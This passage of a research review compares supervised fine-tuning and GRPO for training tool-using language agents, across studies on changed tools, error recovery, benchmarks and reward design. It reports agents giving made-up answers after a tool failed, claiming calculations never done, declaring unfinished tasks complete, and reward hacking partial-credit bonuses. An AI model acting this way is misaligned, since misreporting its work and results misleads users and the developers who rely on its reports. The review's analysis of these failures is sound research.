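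Under these conditions, the number of traces the student needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. The log-probabilities of a trace's tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole trace. A student that learns to match the expert's whole traces will seldom leave the expert's path, so the consequences of leaving it matter less. Ross and Bagnell start from a fixed error rate per step, while Foster, Block and Misra ask how much data it takes to reduce the error on the whole trace, so the two results don't contradict each other.

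Language agents often don't meet the guarantee's conditions. A small student may be unable to represent what a much larger expert does. If the expert followed a plan that isn't in the student's context, as in *MLToolBench*, the student can't reproduce the expert's choices from that context alone. The guarantee also covers only tasks and tools like those in the traces, so it doesn't apply when a tool changes.

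### The same tasks with changed tools

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the tools do change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on map questions in two separate ways, by SFT on successful traces and by GRPO without SFT. An agent might have to find the distance between two places, or the price of a ticket given only a phone number. It had 12 tools, and each question needed one to six steps. A tool might take a phone number and return the name of the place, but no tool went directly from a phone number to a location.

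The 6,050 training questions and 880 test questions were built from separate databases. All names and phone numbers were random strings, so the model couldn't answer from memory. The GRPO reward weighted the correct answer at 0.8 and the format at 0.2. Training continued until both agents stopped improving on the original tools.

On those tools, the GRPO agent answered 91.4% of questions correctly and the SFT agent 82.3%, compared with 29.3% before training. Both made fewer calls than the untrained model's 3.71 per question. The next table shows the effect of each change Lv and colleagues tested. Where they tested a change on three tools separately, the figures are averages of the three.

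| Change | Correct, SFT | Correct, GRPO | Calls, SFT | Calls, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% | 2.88 | 2.68 |
| Irrelevant text around the question | 75.2% | 61.0% | 3.22 | 2.56 |
| Tool renamed with synonyms | 78.5% | 90.3% | 2.87 | 2.66 |
| Tool renamed with a random label | 65.2% | 86.0% | 2.89 | 2.64 |
| Old name kept, but its job moved to a new tool | 49.8% | 68.7% | 2.79 | 2.53 |
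| Tool returns an error, another tool would work | 55.3% | 67.7% | 2.88 | 2.76 |
| Tool returns nothing, another tool would work | 55.2% | 62.5% | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Error message names a replacement tool | 57.3% | 89.1% | 2.91 | 3.07 |
| Order of dependent tools reversed | 39.7% | 43.6% | 2.43 | 1.81 |
| Shortcut tool added | 81.0% | 90.2% | 2.87 | 2.58 |
| Medical tools with the same structure | 59.2% | 87.8% | 2.90 | 2.74 |

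When an error message names a replacement, the agent has to make an extra call to use it. With such messages, the GRPO agent's average rose from 2.68 to 3.07 calls, but the SFT agent's barely changed. The SFT agent made close to 2.9 calls in most of the tests, whatever the tools returned, which suggests that it was following a fixed routine. Lv and colleagues reached the same view from reading its traces.

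The GRPO agent did better in most of the tests, but irrelevant text in the question lowered its score by 30 points and the SFT agent's by only 7. Both did badly when the tools had to run in a different order, often acting as if the old order still applied even though the documentation described the new one. The GRPO agent made only 1.81 calls per question in this test, so a developer who treated low call counts as a sign of efficiency would have rated it highest on a test where it did poorly, one of its worst results.

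Adding a shortcut tool that combined two calls into one helped less than might be expected. Lv and colleagues present this test as a success for GRPO, and the GRPO agent did use the shortcut more, but it saved only a tenth of a call per question on average. The SFT agent saved almost nothing.

The rate of failed calls was a poor guide to which agent was better. With the original version of the tool that looks up adult ticket prices, 0.5% of the SFT agent's calls failed, compared with 9.9% of the GRPO agent's (calculated from ratios that Lv and colleagues report), yet the GRPO agent answered more questions correctly. When the tool's name changed from `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, the SFT agent's failure rate rose to 17.3% and its accuracy fell to 66.9%. The GRPO agent's failure rate stayed at about 10%, and it still answered 90.9% of questions correctly.

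Changing the keyword for a call's arguments from `args` to `arguments` did not harm either agent's performance. This was a much milder change than the new call format that reduced an SFT model's score to zero in the study by Hao and colleagues.

Because a simulated map service might give unrealistic results, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live service that returns driving distances, trained both agents again, and found a similar pattern. However, all of these results come from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and the SFT traces contained no errors. The comparison is therefore between GRPO and imitation of clean traces, and is weaker evidence about imitation of traces that include mistakes and corrections.

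### Noticing an error and answering anyway

In a further test, a necessary tool failed and no other tool could replace it, so the right response was to say that the question couldn't be answered. The untrained model did so 12.2% of the time. After SFT, the rate was between 0% and 0.3% at every stage that Lv and colleagues checked. It was also low after GRPO, though some of the GRPO agent's traces contain a proper refusal.

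The two agents tended to fail differently. In one trace, the SFT agent called a tool to get the distance between two points, and the call returned a message that the tool was unavailable. The agent then wrote that it had calculated the distance and answered 10,343.2 metres. In the same situation, the GRPO agent wrote that the tool was unavailable, proposed to "assume" a distance of about 10,000 metres, and gave that as its answer.

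Lv and colleagues conclude that the SFT agent often fails to register the error, while the GRPO agent registers it but answers anyway. They attribute the GRPO agent's behaviour to its outcome reward, which favours guessing over admitting failure, as in the supplier task.

The contrast rests mainly on example traces, and one complicates it because the SFT agent read a tool's message but failed to use it correctly. According to the message, a setting called "mode" now had to be 3. The agent repeated this in its reasoning, made up an explanation of what mode 3 meant, and then looked up an irrelevant phone number.

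Both agents give the user a made-up distance, so the difference between them matters more to a developer than to the user. If the agent ignores errors, its training traces should include errors and sensible responses to them. If it recognizes errors but answers anyway, the reward for an honest refusal has to be higher than the reward for a guess.

### What altered traces repair

Lv and colleagues tried the first of these remedies by altering 30% of the SFT traces. Some of the altered traces contained unexpected feedback, such as a notice that a tool was obsolete, followed by the right correction. Others contained a fatal error followed by a refusal, or had new names and descriptions for the tools. They tested each alteration alone and all three together. The first three columns of results show how much of its original accuracy the agent lost:

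| SFT traces | Old name, job moved | Error names a replacement | Reversed order | Refused after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.4% | 45.3% | 28.0% | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback | 30.1% | 3.2% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors | 38.9% | 36.5% | 31.7% | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools | 14.9% | 34.2% | 10.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 4.1% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 99.6% |

The agent learned mostly what the altered traces demonstrated. Training on unexpected feedback hardly affected refusals, and training on refusals helped little when an error message named a replacement tool. The agent trained on all three kinds of altered traces refused almost every impossible question but followed nearly all suggestions to use another tool, so it hadn't learned to give up at any error.

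The size of two of the repairs is uncertain. For the agent trained on clean traces, Lv and colleagues' detailed results elsewhere imply a loss of about 30% when the error names a replacement and 52% when the order is reversed, not 45.3% and 28.0%. The refusal figures don't have this problem, and they suggest that imitation can teach an agent when to stop if the traces show it, which the clean traces never did.

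Altering traces takes less work than DAgger, and both methods add mistakes and surprises to the training data together with a good response. In DAgger, the situations come from the student's own behaviour, while a developer who alters traces has to guess which problems will occur. Lv and colleagues generated their alterations without reference to the exact changes in the tests, but both the alterations and the tests included renamed tools, redirections and fatal errors. An agent trained this way could still be unable to recover from other kinds of problems.

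### Failures without a bad call

Software repair shows more directly how basic errors relate to failure. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 traces of a coding agent working on real Python projects. It looked for "hallucinated" calls, which rely on something that doesn't exist, such as a missing file or a module with the wrong name. Unlike fabricated results, these are real calls for which the tool returns an error. People checked each candidate and confirmed 9,595 such calls.

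| Measure | Failed traces | Successful traces |
|---|---|---|
| Number of traces | 3,560 | 838 |
| Traces with at least one hallucinated call | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| Hallucinated calls per affected trace | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Actions per trace | 30.1 | 16.1 |
| Hallucinated calls as a share of all actions | 8.2% | 6.2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the totals. Nearly a third of the successful traces contained at least one of these errors. More than half of the failed traces contained none, so eliminating every hallucinated call would not have fixed what made them fail.

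Basic errors were more common in failed traces, partly because those traces were almost twice as long, which gave the agent more opportunities to make a mistake. The error rate per action differed by only two percentage points. Difficulty with the task may also make traces longer, since an agent that doesn't know how to proceed will try more things, including opening files that don't exist.

When the agent recovered from one of these errors, it typically needed 3 steps and about 22,400 tokens to get a working version of the call. In 30.3% of the cases that Shan and colleagues followed, it never retried successfully, and typically carried on for another 18 steps before failing the task.

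Shan and colleagues also built a program, StateMirror, that checks a call before it runs. It identifies the conditions the call depends on, such as a certain file existing, and checks whether the project meets them. If not, it tells the agent exactly what is wrong. In live runs, agents corrected 97.8% of the calls it flagged. On 79 tasks affected by hallucinated calls, StateMirror reduced running time by 15.8% and tokens by 11.8%, but the agents solved about as many tasks as before.

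This is better evidence than the comparison of traces because it changes the basic errors but not the model. The agents saved time on errors they could often have recovered from, but had as much difficulty as before finding and fixing the bug. With 79 tasks, the test could have missed a small improvement, but probably not a large one.

In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared errors across many models. Their benchmark has 108 tasks in 32 applications, including email, spreadsheets and online shops, and a script checks the final state of each application. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks, and the others completed between 3.7% and 30.6%. The models date from 2025, so these scores don't show what agents can do now.

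Li and colleagues found no significant correlation across the models between success and how often a tool returned an error. They suggest that error messages can help an agent learn how a tool works. Calls to tools that didn't exist seemed more harmful, and the leading models rarely made them. But with at most 17 models to compare, even a moderate correlation might not have reached significance.

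For most of the models, attempts with errors succeeded less often than attempts without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. A model that explores a lot may still run into more errors than a cautious one and do better overall. For any given model, hard tasks tend to produce both more errors and more failures, so we can't infer from the correlation within a model how many failures the errors caused.

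The results also don't fit the idea that agents fail because small risks add up over many steps. Li and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by average number of turns. The group with the most turns was about as hard as the middle one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted every task three times. If every attempt had had the same 38.6% chance of success, the model would have failed all three attempts on 23% of the tasks, but it did so on 48%. Some excess is expected because tasks differ in difficulty, but this suggests that many failures came from something the model reliably got wrong, rather than from slips that another attempt would have avoided.

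### What valid calls leave out

Some of those failures began with a wrong plan. In one task from the Tool Decathlon, Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the best of several saved models and upload it with a completed description page. It made 47 calls, ran the evaluation script itself when it found no saved scores, and picked the best model. But it never tried to upload the images that the page displays, an omission that can happen even when every call succeeds.

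DeepSeek-V3.1 had a different planning problem. It had to add licence information to some online datasets, but its tool couldn't make the change. The instructions pointed to a file containing an access token, which the agent could have used in a short program. It never tried this, and finished by telling the user the correct licence without adding it to the datasets.

Better execution doesn't ensure that an agent finds the right plan. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, scored 30.16% on a scale based on how efficiently people play, about four times the previous best. A language model that reviewed one of Opus 5's successful games wrote that once the agent had found the right way to understand the game, "execution is extremely reliable". The review covers only one game,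 but it distinguishes finding a plan from carrying it out.

An agent can also misread a correct result. In the study by Lv and colleagues, the SFT agent made a valid tool call and received an accurate discounted ticket price of 18.8, from which it had to work out the original price. The discounted price was a tenth of the original, so the answer was 188. The agent wrote that it was dividing 18.8 by 0.1 but gave 94, the result of dividing by 0.2.

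A valid call can hide missing information. A user asked the GRPO agent for the distance between two points but left out the latitude of one of them. The agent filled the gap with the other point's latitude. The tool returned 8,311.98 metres, and the agent gave this as the answer. A check for fabricated observations would find nothing wrong, because the agent made up an input to the tool and reported the output accurately.

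Some agents stop too early. Claude Sonnet 4 had to collect tasks from the work of more than ten developers in a shared project and add them to a tracker. The tracker should have had 116 rows, but the agent stopped at 91 because it hadn't looked through all the files. Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyse the popular songs of the 1940s and make one sheet for each year. After 66 turns it had finished only 1940, but it declared the task complete and wrote that the user could repeat the same steps for 1941 to 1949.

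The instructions had warned the agent that declaring the task complete would permanently end the attempt. A harness can reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but it can reject a premature "done" only if it has criteria for a finished task, such as ten sheets or 116 rows. An agent can learn from expert traces how to list such criteria and check its work against them.

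## What reinforcement learning adds after imitation, and when imitation can be skipped

Reinforcement learning after SFT works from the agent's own attempts, so it should help most where the agent already succeeds some of the time.

### From occasional to regular success

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OPENFORGE RL*, trained agents inside harnesses that people really use, such as OpenAI's Codex. Their main agent, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, does everyday tasks like reading email and updating support tickets. It first went through SFT on 892 successful traces from a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, and then through GRPO on 343 tasks. The table shows its results on ClawEval, a benchmark of such tasks, in the benchmark's own simple harness:

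| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 26.1% | 36.2% | 45.1% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 39.8% | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| Three successes in three attempts | 14.3% | 21.7% | 31.7% |

SFT raised the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once by 12.3 points, compared with 3.8 for GRPO, while GRPO did more to increase the number of tasks it solved every time. In the Codex harness, however, GRPO also raised the share of tasks solved at least once, from 35.4% to 51.5%. Some of those tasks may have been possible but unlikely before GRPO, since a task with a 10% chance of success per attempt has only a 27% chance of being solved at least once in three attempts.

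Yu and colleagues compared 100 traces from each stage to see what had changed. In the ZeroClaw harness, calls to the general-purpose command line fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of all calls, and the agent used more of the tools made for the job. Its traces also became slightly shorter. In Codex, the agent more often recovered from a failed command, read back what it had written, and used the tools that the task required. Recovery was still its weakest ability. They suspect that recovery needs dedicated training data. This fits the map-question study, where SFT on altered traces taught an agent to respond well to errors.

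The increase in self-checking is the opposite of what happened in *MLToolBench*, where GRPO with an outcome reward removed most of the checks that SFT had taught. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that reading back a file exposes a mistake the agent can fix at once, while a diagnostic test helps only later.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the training carries over to other harnesses. An agent trained only in ZeroClaw improved from 32.5% to 46.0% there, but only from 12.2% to 16.8% in Codex. An agent trained in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together reached 48.5% in ZeroClaw and 32.5% in Codex. Both agents were trained with SFT and GRPO, so the comparison doesn't show which stage needs the variety of harnesses. No agent in the study skipped SFT, so the results show what GRPO adds to imitation but not whether imitation was necessary.

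### A larger agent, stage by stage

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), by the Agents-A1 team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues that supervised fine-tuning alone isn't enough for tool use, because an agent has to learn when to call a tool, how to recover from errors and when the task is complete. A wrong early call may cause problems only many turns later, and an agent that stops too soon can still write a fluent final message. The team therefore wants training to score whole attempts.

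Its agent, Agents-A1, has 35 billion parameters. SFT used about 100,000 traces averaging 45,000 tokens. The team then trained separate specialist models, using reinforcement learning for search, instruction following and tool calling, but only SFT for science. In the last stage, Agents-A1 made its own attempts while the relevant specialist supplied target probabilities for its next tokens. Here are some of the scores:

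| Benchmark | Before training | After SFT | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 59.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 61.0 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| MLE-Bench-Lite (machine-learning contests) | 24.2 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
| VitaBench (delivery, shop and travel services) | 26.0 | 37.3 | 38.8 |
| MatTools (materials-science software) | 21.0 | 37.0 | 47.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 47.4 | 41.6 | 47.6 |
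| IFBench (following detailed instructions) | 70.2 | 68.7 | 80.6 |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement in search. It also lowered two of the scores, which the last stage restored or raised. The team attributes the drop to conflict between long reasoning in a single turn and short reasoning between many tool calls.

The final agent learned from specialists instead of from rewards, so the last column doesn't measure reinforcement learning directly. For tool calling, the team reports a score for a specialist trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning (44.2 on VitaBench), but none for it after SFT alone. The claim that SFT is insufficient for tool calling is reasonable, but these scores don't test it. The τ²-bench results are hard to use because the starting model scored 81.2 in its developer's report and 32.5 when the team ran it.

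The tool-calling specialist's reward is a useful example of partial credit. An attempt earned 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, but the team also ranked the failures by the share of a checklist that each had satisfied:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,\mathbf{1}[\text{attempt } i \text{ failed}]\;A_i^{\text{checklist}}$$

The checklist advantage compares failures only with other failures. If every attempt at a task fails, the outcome term is zero for all of them, but the agent can still learn from the difference between a near miss and one that was far off. For this stage, the team needed only 64 hard tasks, which it reused many times.

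### When GRPO has little to add

GRPO after SFT can also fail to improve an agent, or make it worse. Gan, Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to complete short tasks on simple web pages by clicking and typing (*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, 2026). They ran GRPO 18 times on 11 tasks, varying the learning rate, the KL penalty and other settings, and tested each agent with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

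The agent solved 49.1% of test episodes after SFT and 52.7% after the best GRPO run, a difference well within noise. Runs that started without SFT also reached 52.7% at best. A learning rate of 0.00001 lowered the success rate by about 15 points, and 0.00002 lowered it to zero. A KL penalty prevented the collapse at the higher rate, but the agent then succeeded and failed on exactly the same episodes as before GRPO.

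Gan and colleagues then used the same recipe on ten other tasks, where the SFT agent did better with sampling than with greedy decoding. On a line-drawing task, for example, it never succeeded with greedy decoding but succeeded more than half the time with sampling. Across the ten tasks, it solved 20% of episodes with greedy decoding. Runs at a low learning rate, which had changed nothing on the first set of tasks, gained 12 to 18 points, and the best run overall gained 22.

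On the first set, greedy decoding succeeded 49% of the time and sampling 32–38%. Gan and colleagues conclude that GRPO can help only when sampling does better than greedy decoding, and suggest measuring the gap before training. The check takes little compute and is worth doing, but the conclusion is too strong. If an agent succeeds in 35% of sampled attempts on every task, about 97% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, so GRPO has plenty to compare. The success rate of sampling may just have to rise some way before it passes that of greedy decoding.

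Two details weaken the contrast between the two sets of tasks. Gan and colleagues describe the first 11 tasks as largely mastered, though the agent failed half of the episodes. They also chose the other ten partly because greedy decoding did relatively badly on them, so some of the gain may be regression to the mean. In a separate pilot with 30 test episodes, expert supervision raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, and GRPO did not improve success from any starting point.

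### Skipping SFT when the reward checks each call

The best-known case for leaving out SFT is *ToolRL*, in which Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on 4,000 examples. They call GRPO without SFT a "cold start", though the term usually means doing SFT before RL. They split longer dialogues into single steps, each with the correct history and a known correct next call.

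Their reward compares the model's call with the correct one piece by piece. It counts matching tool names, parameter names and parameter values, and scales the total $M$ by the highest possible total $M_{\max}$:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 6\,\frac{M}{M_{\max}} - 3$$

The format term is 1 if the output has the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. If the correct call in the supplier task is `get_quote` with three suppliers and a quantity of 40, the output has four points to match: the tool, the set of parameter names and the two values.

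| What the model writes | Points matched | Reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct call | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The right suppliers, but "forty" as the quantity | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The right tool and parameter names, both values wrong | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented quotes and no call | 0 | −3 | 0 |

If a group contains only the three wrong outputs, an all-or-nothing reward gives GRPO no training signal. The detailed reward still scores a faulty call higher than invented quotes, so the model can learn to call the tool before it has ever called it correctly. This is part of what the model would otherwise have to learn from expert traces.

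Qian and colleagues compared GRPO alone with SFT on the same 4,000 examples, and with GRPO after SFT on 400 selected examples. These are overall scores on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark from the collapse experiments:

| Model | Untrained | SFT on 4,000 | SFT on 400, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 40.7% | 40.9% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 53.0% |
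| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 44.1% |

GRPO alone did best for all three Qwen models and practically tied with SFT for Llama. Qian and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model memorize the training examples. Starting the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from SFT led to higher rewards during training but worse test results.

For the largest model, though, SFT lowered accuracy and trained it to call tools whether or not they helped, and GRPO afterwards corrected neither problem. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that the model answers with a search tool, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 28.8% after SFT on 400 examples, while the number of calls per question rose from 1.42 to 3.71. GRPO then left both almost unchanged, at 29.6% and 3.70. After both stages, the model rejected irrelevant tools only 14.2% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the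 untrained model and 76.7% after GRPO alone.

SFT on the same 400 examples more than doubled the smallest Qwen model's BFCL score, to 40.2%, but GRPO alone still scored higher than SFT followed by GRPO. A harmful SFT stage therefore can't explain the whole result. The effect of starting from SFT also depended on the RL algorithm. With PPO instead of GRPO, it helped all four models on a second benchmark, API-Bank, but hurt three of the four on BFCL.

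The models that Qian and colleagues trained "without SFT" skipped only a further round of imitation. Every model in the comparison was an instruction-tuned release, so its developer had already trained it on example answers.

### A near tie, and a disagreement about partial credit

In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues made a more even comparison. They collected 5,518 correct traces from DeepSeek-R1, each with a single turn of tool calls, and trained Qwen2.5 models on them in several ways. The reward was 1 if both the reasoning format and the whole call were correct, and 0 otherwise.

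| Training | Average on BFCL's single-turn tests |
|---|---|
| SFT on all traces, without their reasoning | 81.47% |
| SFT on all traces, with their reasoning | 82.71% |
| GRPO on half the tasks | 83.01% |
| SFT on half, then GRPO on the other half | 83.17% |
| GRPO on all tasks | 83.24% |

Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that SFT before reinforcement learning isn't necessarily better. They also write that SFT may hinder performance, but a difference of 0.07 points is too small to show that. Adding SFT to the half-size GRPO run raised the score by 0.16 points, which is also too small to show an effect. In this setting, imitating first made no visible difference.

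The two studies disagree about whether partial credit helps. Qian and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing match lowered the BFCL score from 46.2% to 36.7% for the smallest Qwen model, and from 53.0% to 51.4% for the next size up. Zhang and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter model small bonuses for the right format and tool name, and its average score fell from 84.8% to 82.6%. They attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which a model collects the bonuses without making the correct tool call.

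The models' starting ability may explain the difference. The 7-billion-parameter model already scored 77% on the single-turn tests, so most groups probably contained a fully correct call, leaving little for the bonuses to add. Zhang and colleagues report that their all-or-nothing reward only slightly improved models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, whereas the detailed reward in *ToolRL* more than doubled the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The studies used different data and test categories, so this explanation is an inference.

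### Using an expert as a judge

A stronger model can help without supplying traces to imitate. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, had Gemma 2 make 50,000 attempts at questions that need several searches, then split each attempt into steps. During training, Gemma 2 wrote a new action at each saved step, and a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored how reasonable the action was. No tools ran during this stage, and the reward did not use reference answers.

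The 27-billion-parameter version improved from 58.6% to 67.8% on HotPotQA, the source of its training questions, and from 35.4% to 43.6% on MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions. Smaller versions improved on familiar questions but generalized less well.

Goldie and colleagues found that when they used SFT on the same kind of data, it was critical to keep only attempts that ended in the right answer. Their own method worked best when they kept attempts in which every step looked reasonable, whether or not the answer was right. SFT raises the probability of everything in a bad trace, while their method uses the trace only as a set of situations and has a judge score what the model does in them. Their method therefore depends less on clean traces than SFT does, but it relies more on the judge.

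### Both starting points in customer support

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, compared the two starting points with a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Their agent answers customers' questions about a referral programme. It has seven tools for looking up customer records and programme rules, and up to 16 turns. The core of its reward for a text answer is

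$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$$

where $p$ measures how well the agent's factual claims are supported by what it retrieved in that attempt, and $c$ measures how much of a human operator's verified answer it covers. Under this reward, a made-up quote earns nothing, even if it happens to be right. Additional terms reward relevant lookups and penalize broken rules and overlong attempts. The lookup term proved necessary because earlier agents had nearly stopped consulting the rules.

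For SFT, GPT-5.5 produced traces by working through real support conversations. A judge removed traces with flawed answers, and Stoianov and colleagues dropped unfinished ones, leaving 8,178 traces. The next table gives results on 500 real conversations. A judge flagged an answer if it made unsupported claims, distorted the evidence or broke a rule.

| Agent | Flagged answers | Responses that met the customer's need | Responses that gave an answer |
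|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.5, the expert | 15.8% | 82.9% | 70.9% |
| SFT | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9.4% | 74.2% | 77.0% |
| GRPO alone | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Both GRPO agents made fewer unsupported claims than the expert. The agent that started from SFT met customers' needs slightly more often but answered less often, instead asking a question, handing over to a person or ending the exchange. Stoianov and colleagues suggest that this agent learned some of the expert's preferences about when to answer during SFT, and that GRPO only partly changed them.

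The paper didn't test that explanation, and its results suggest that the filter also contributed. Before the judge removed flagged traces, the SFT agent answered 70.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-5.5. After filtering, it answered 60.2% of the time and ended the exchange in 22.9% of cases, up from 15.2%. The filter removed bad answers but kept exits, which contain no claims to flag, so exits made up a larger share of the remaining examples.

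On live traffic, the agent trained with GRPO alone closed 84.4% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 82.2% for the agent trained with SFT alone. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of the GRPO agent's conversations and 3.1% of the SFT agent's. The agent trained with both never served customers, so the live results don't show whether GRPO works better with or without SFT first.

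In about 5–7% of cases in the SFT experiments, the student also kept repeating a call that had returned nothing, even after the harness flagged the repetition. To teach it to stop, Stoianov and colleagues inserted two identical calls into some traces, followed by the harness's real message and a sensible response. They masked the inserted calls so that the student would learn the response without being trained on the repetition. They don't report how often the student still repeated calls afterwards.

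With only a tenth or a quarter of the training data, the student couldn't keep its calls in a valid format and got stuck in loops. A small SFT stage can cause the basic errors it is meant to prevent. The number of traces needed varies between setups, since the OpenForge agent did well with 892.

### Choosing where to start

The next table sets out the direct comparisons, including two from earlier sections. Scores are comparable only within a row.

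| Study and model size | Task | Reward | RL alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Internalizing the Future*, 2B | Several searches | Final answer | 23.3 | 46.1 |
| *MLToolBench*, 35B | Up to 50 steps | Final result | 41.2 | 48.0 |
| Gan and colleagues, 4B (best runs) | Short web tasks | Final result | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| Stoianov and colleagues, 27B (needs met) | Up to 16 turns | Detailed score for the answer | 71.5 | 74.2 |
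| Zhang and colleagues | One turn | Exact call | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| Qian and colleagues, 7B | Mostly one step | Detailed match with the call | 58.4 | 39.3 |

SFT helped most where the agent needed many steps and the reward depended only on the final outcome, and least where the reward checked each tool call. This is probably because rewarding calls teaches the agent to make them directly, while under an outcome reward, guessing can earn more reward than calling a tool. But the studies also differ in their models, traces and algorithms, and none varied task length alone.

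A developer can start by running the untrained model several times on each of a few hundred tasks, in the harness it will eventually use. If the model rarely writes valid calls, or almost never takes a step that the task requires, SFT should come first. If its calls are usually valid and the reward can check them, the developer can try reinforcement learning directly. In between these cases, the developer will learn more from short reinforcement learning runs with and without SFT first than from the published results.

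If SFT comes first, the developer should test the model on unfamiliar tools and on requests that no tool can serve before starting reinforcement learning. A model that SFT has made worse is a poor starting point, as *ToolRL* shows with its 7-billion-parameter model.

The parts of this rule have unequal support:

| Advice | Support |
|---|---|
| Use SFT first if the agent's calls are unreliable and only the final answer earns a reward | Tested with search agents; the link to unreliable calls is inferred |
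| Skip SFT for single calls that the reward can check | Tested in two studies, one clear win and one tie, with small models from 2025 |
| Use SFT first for long tasks | Tested in *MLToolBench*; inferred for other long tasks |
| Discard an SFT model that does worse than its starting point | Inferred from one model in *ToolRL* |
| Expect little from GRPO if greedy decoding beats sampling | Tested in one study of a small web agent |
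| Any exact threshold for valid calls or number of traces | Untested |

If reinforcement learning stalls because every attempt at some tasks fails, the developer can still switch to SFT on just those tasks, as in the runs that alternated SFT and reinforcement learning.
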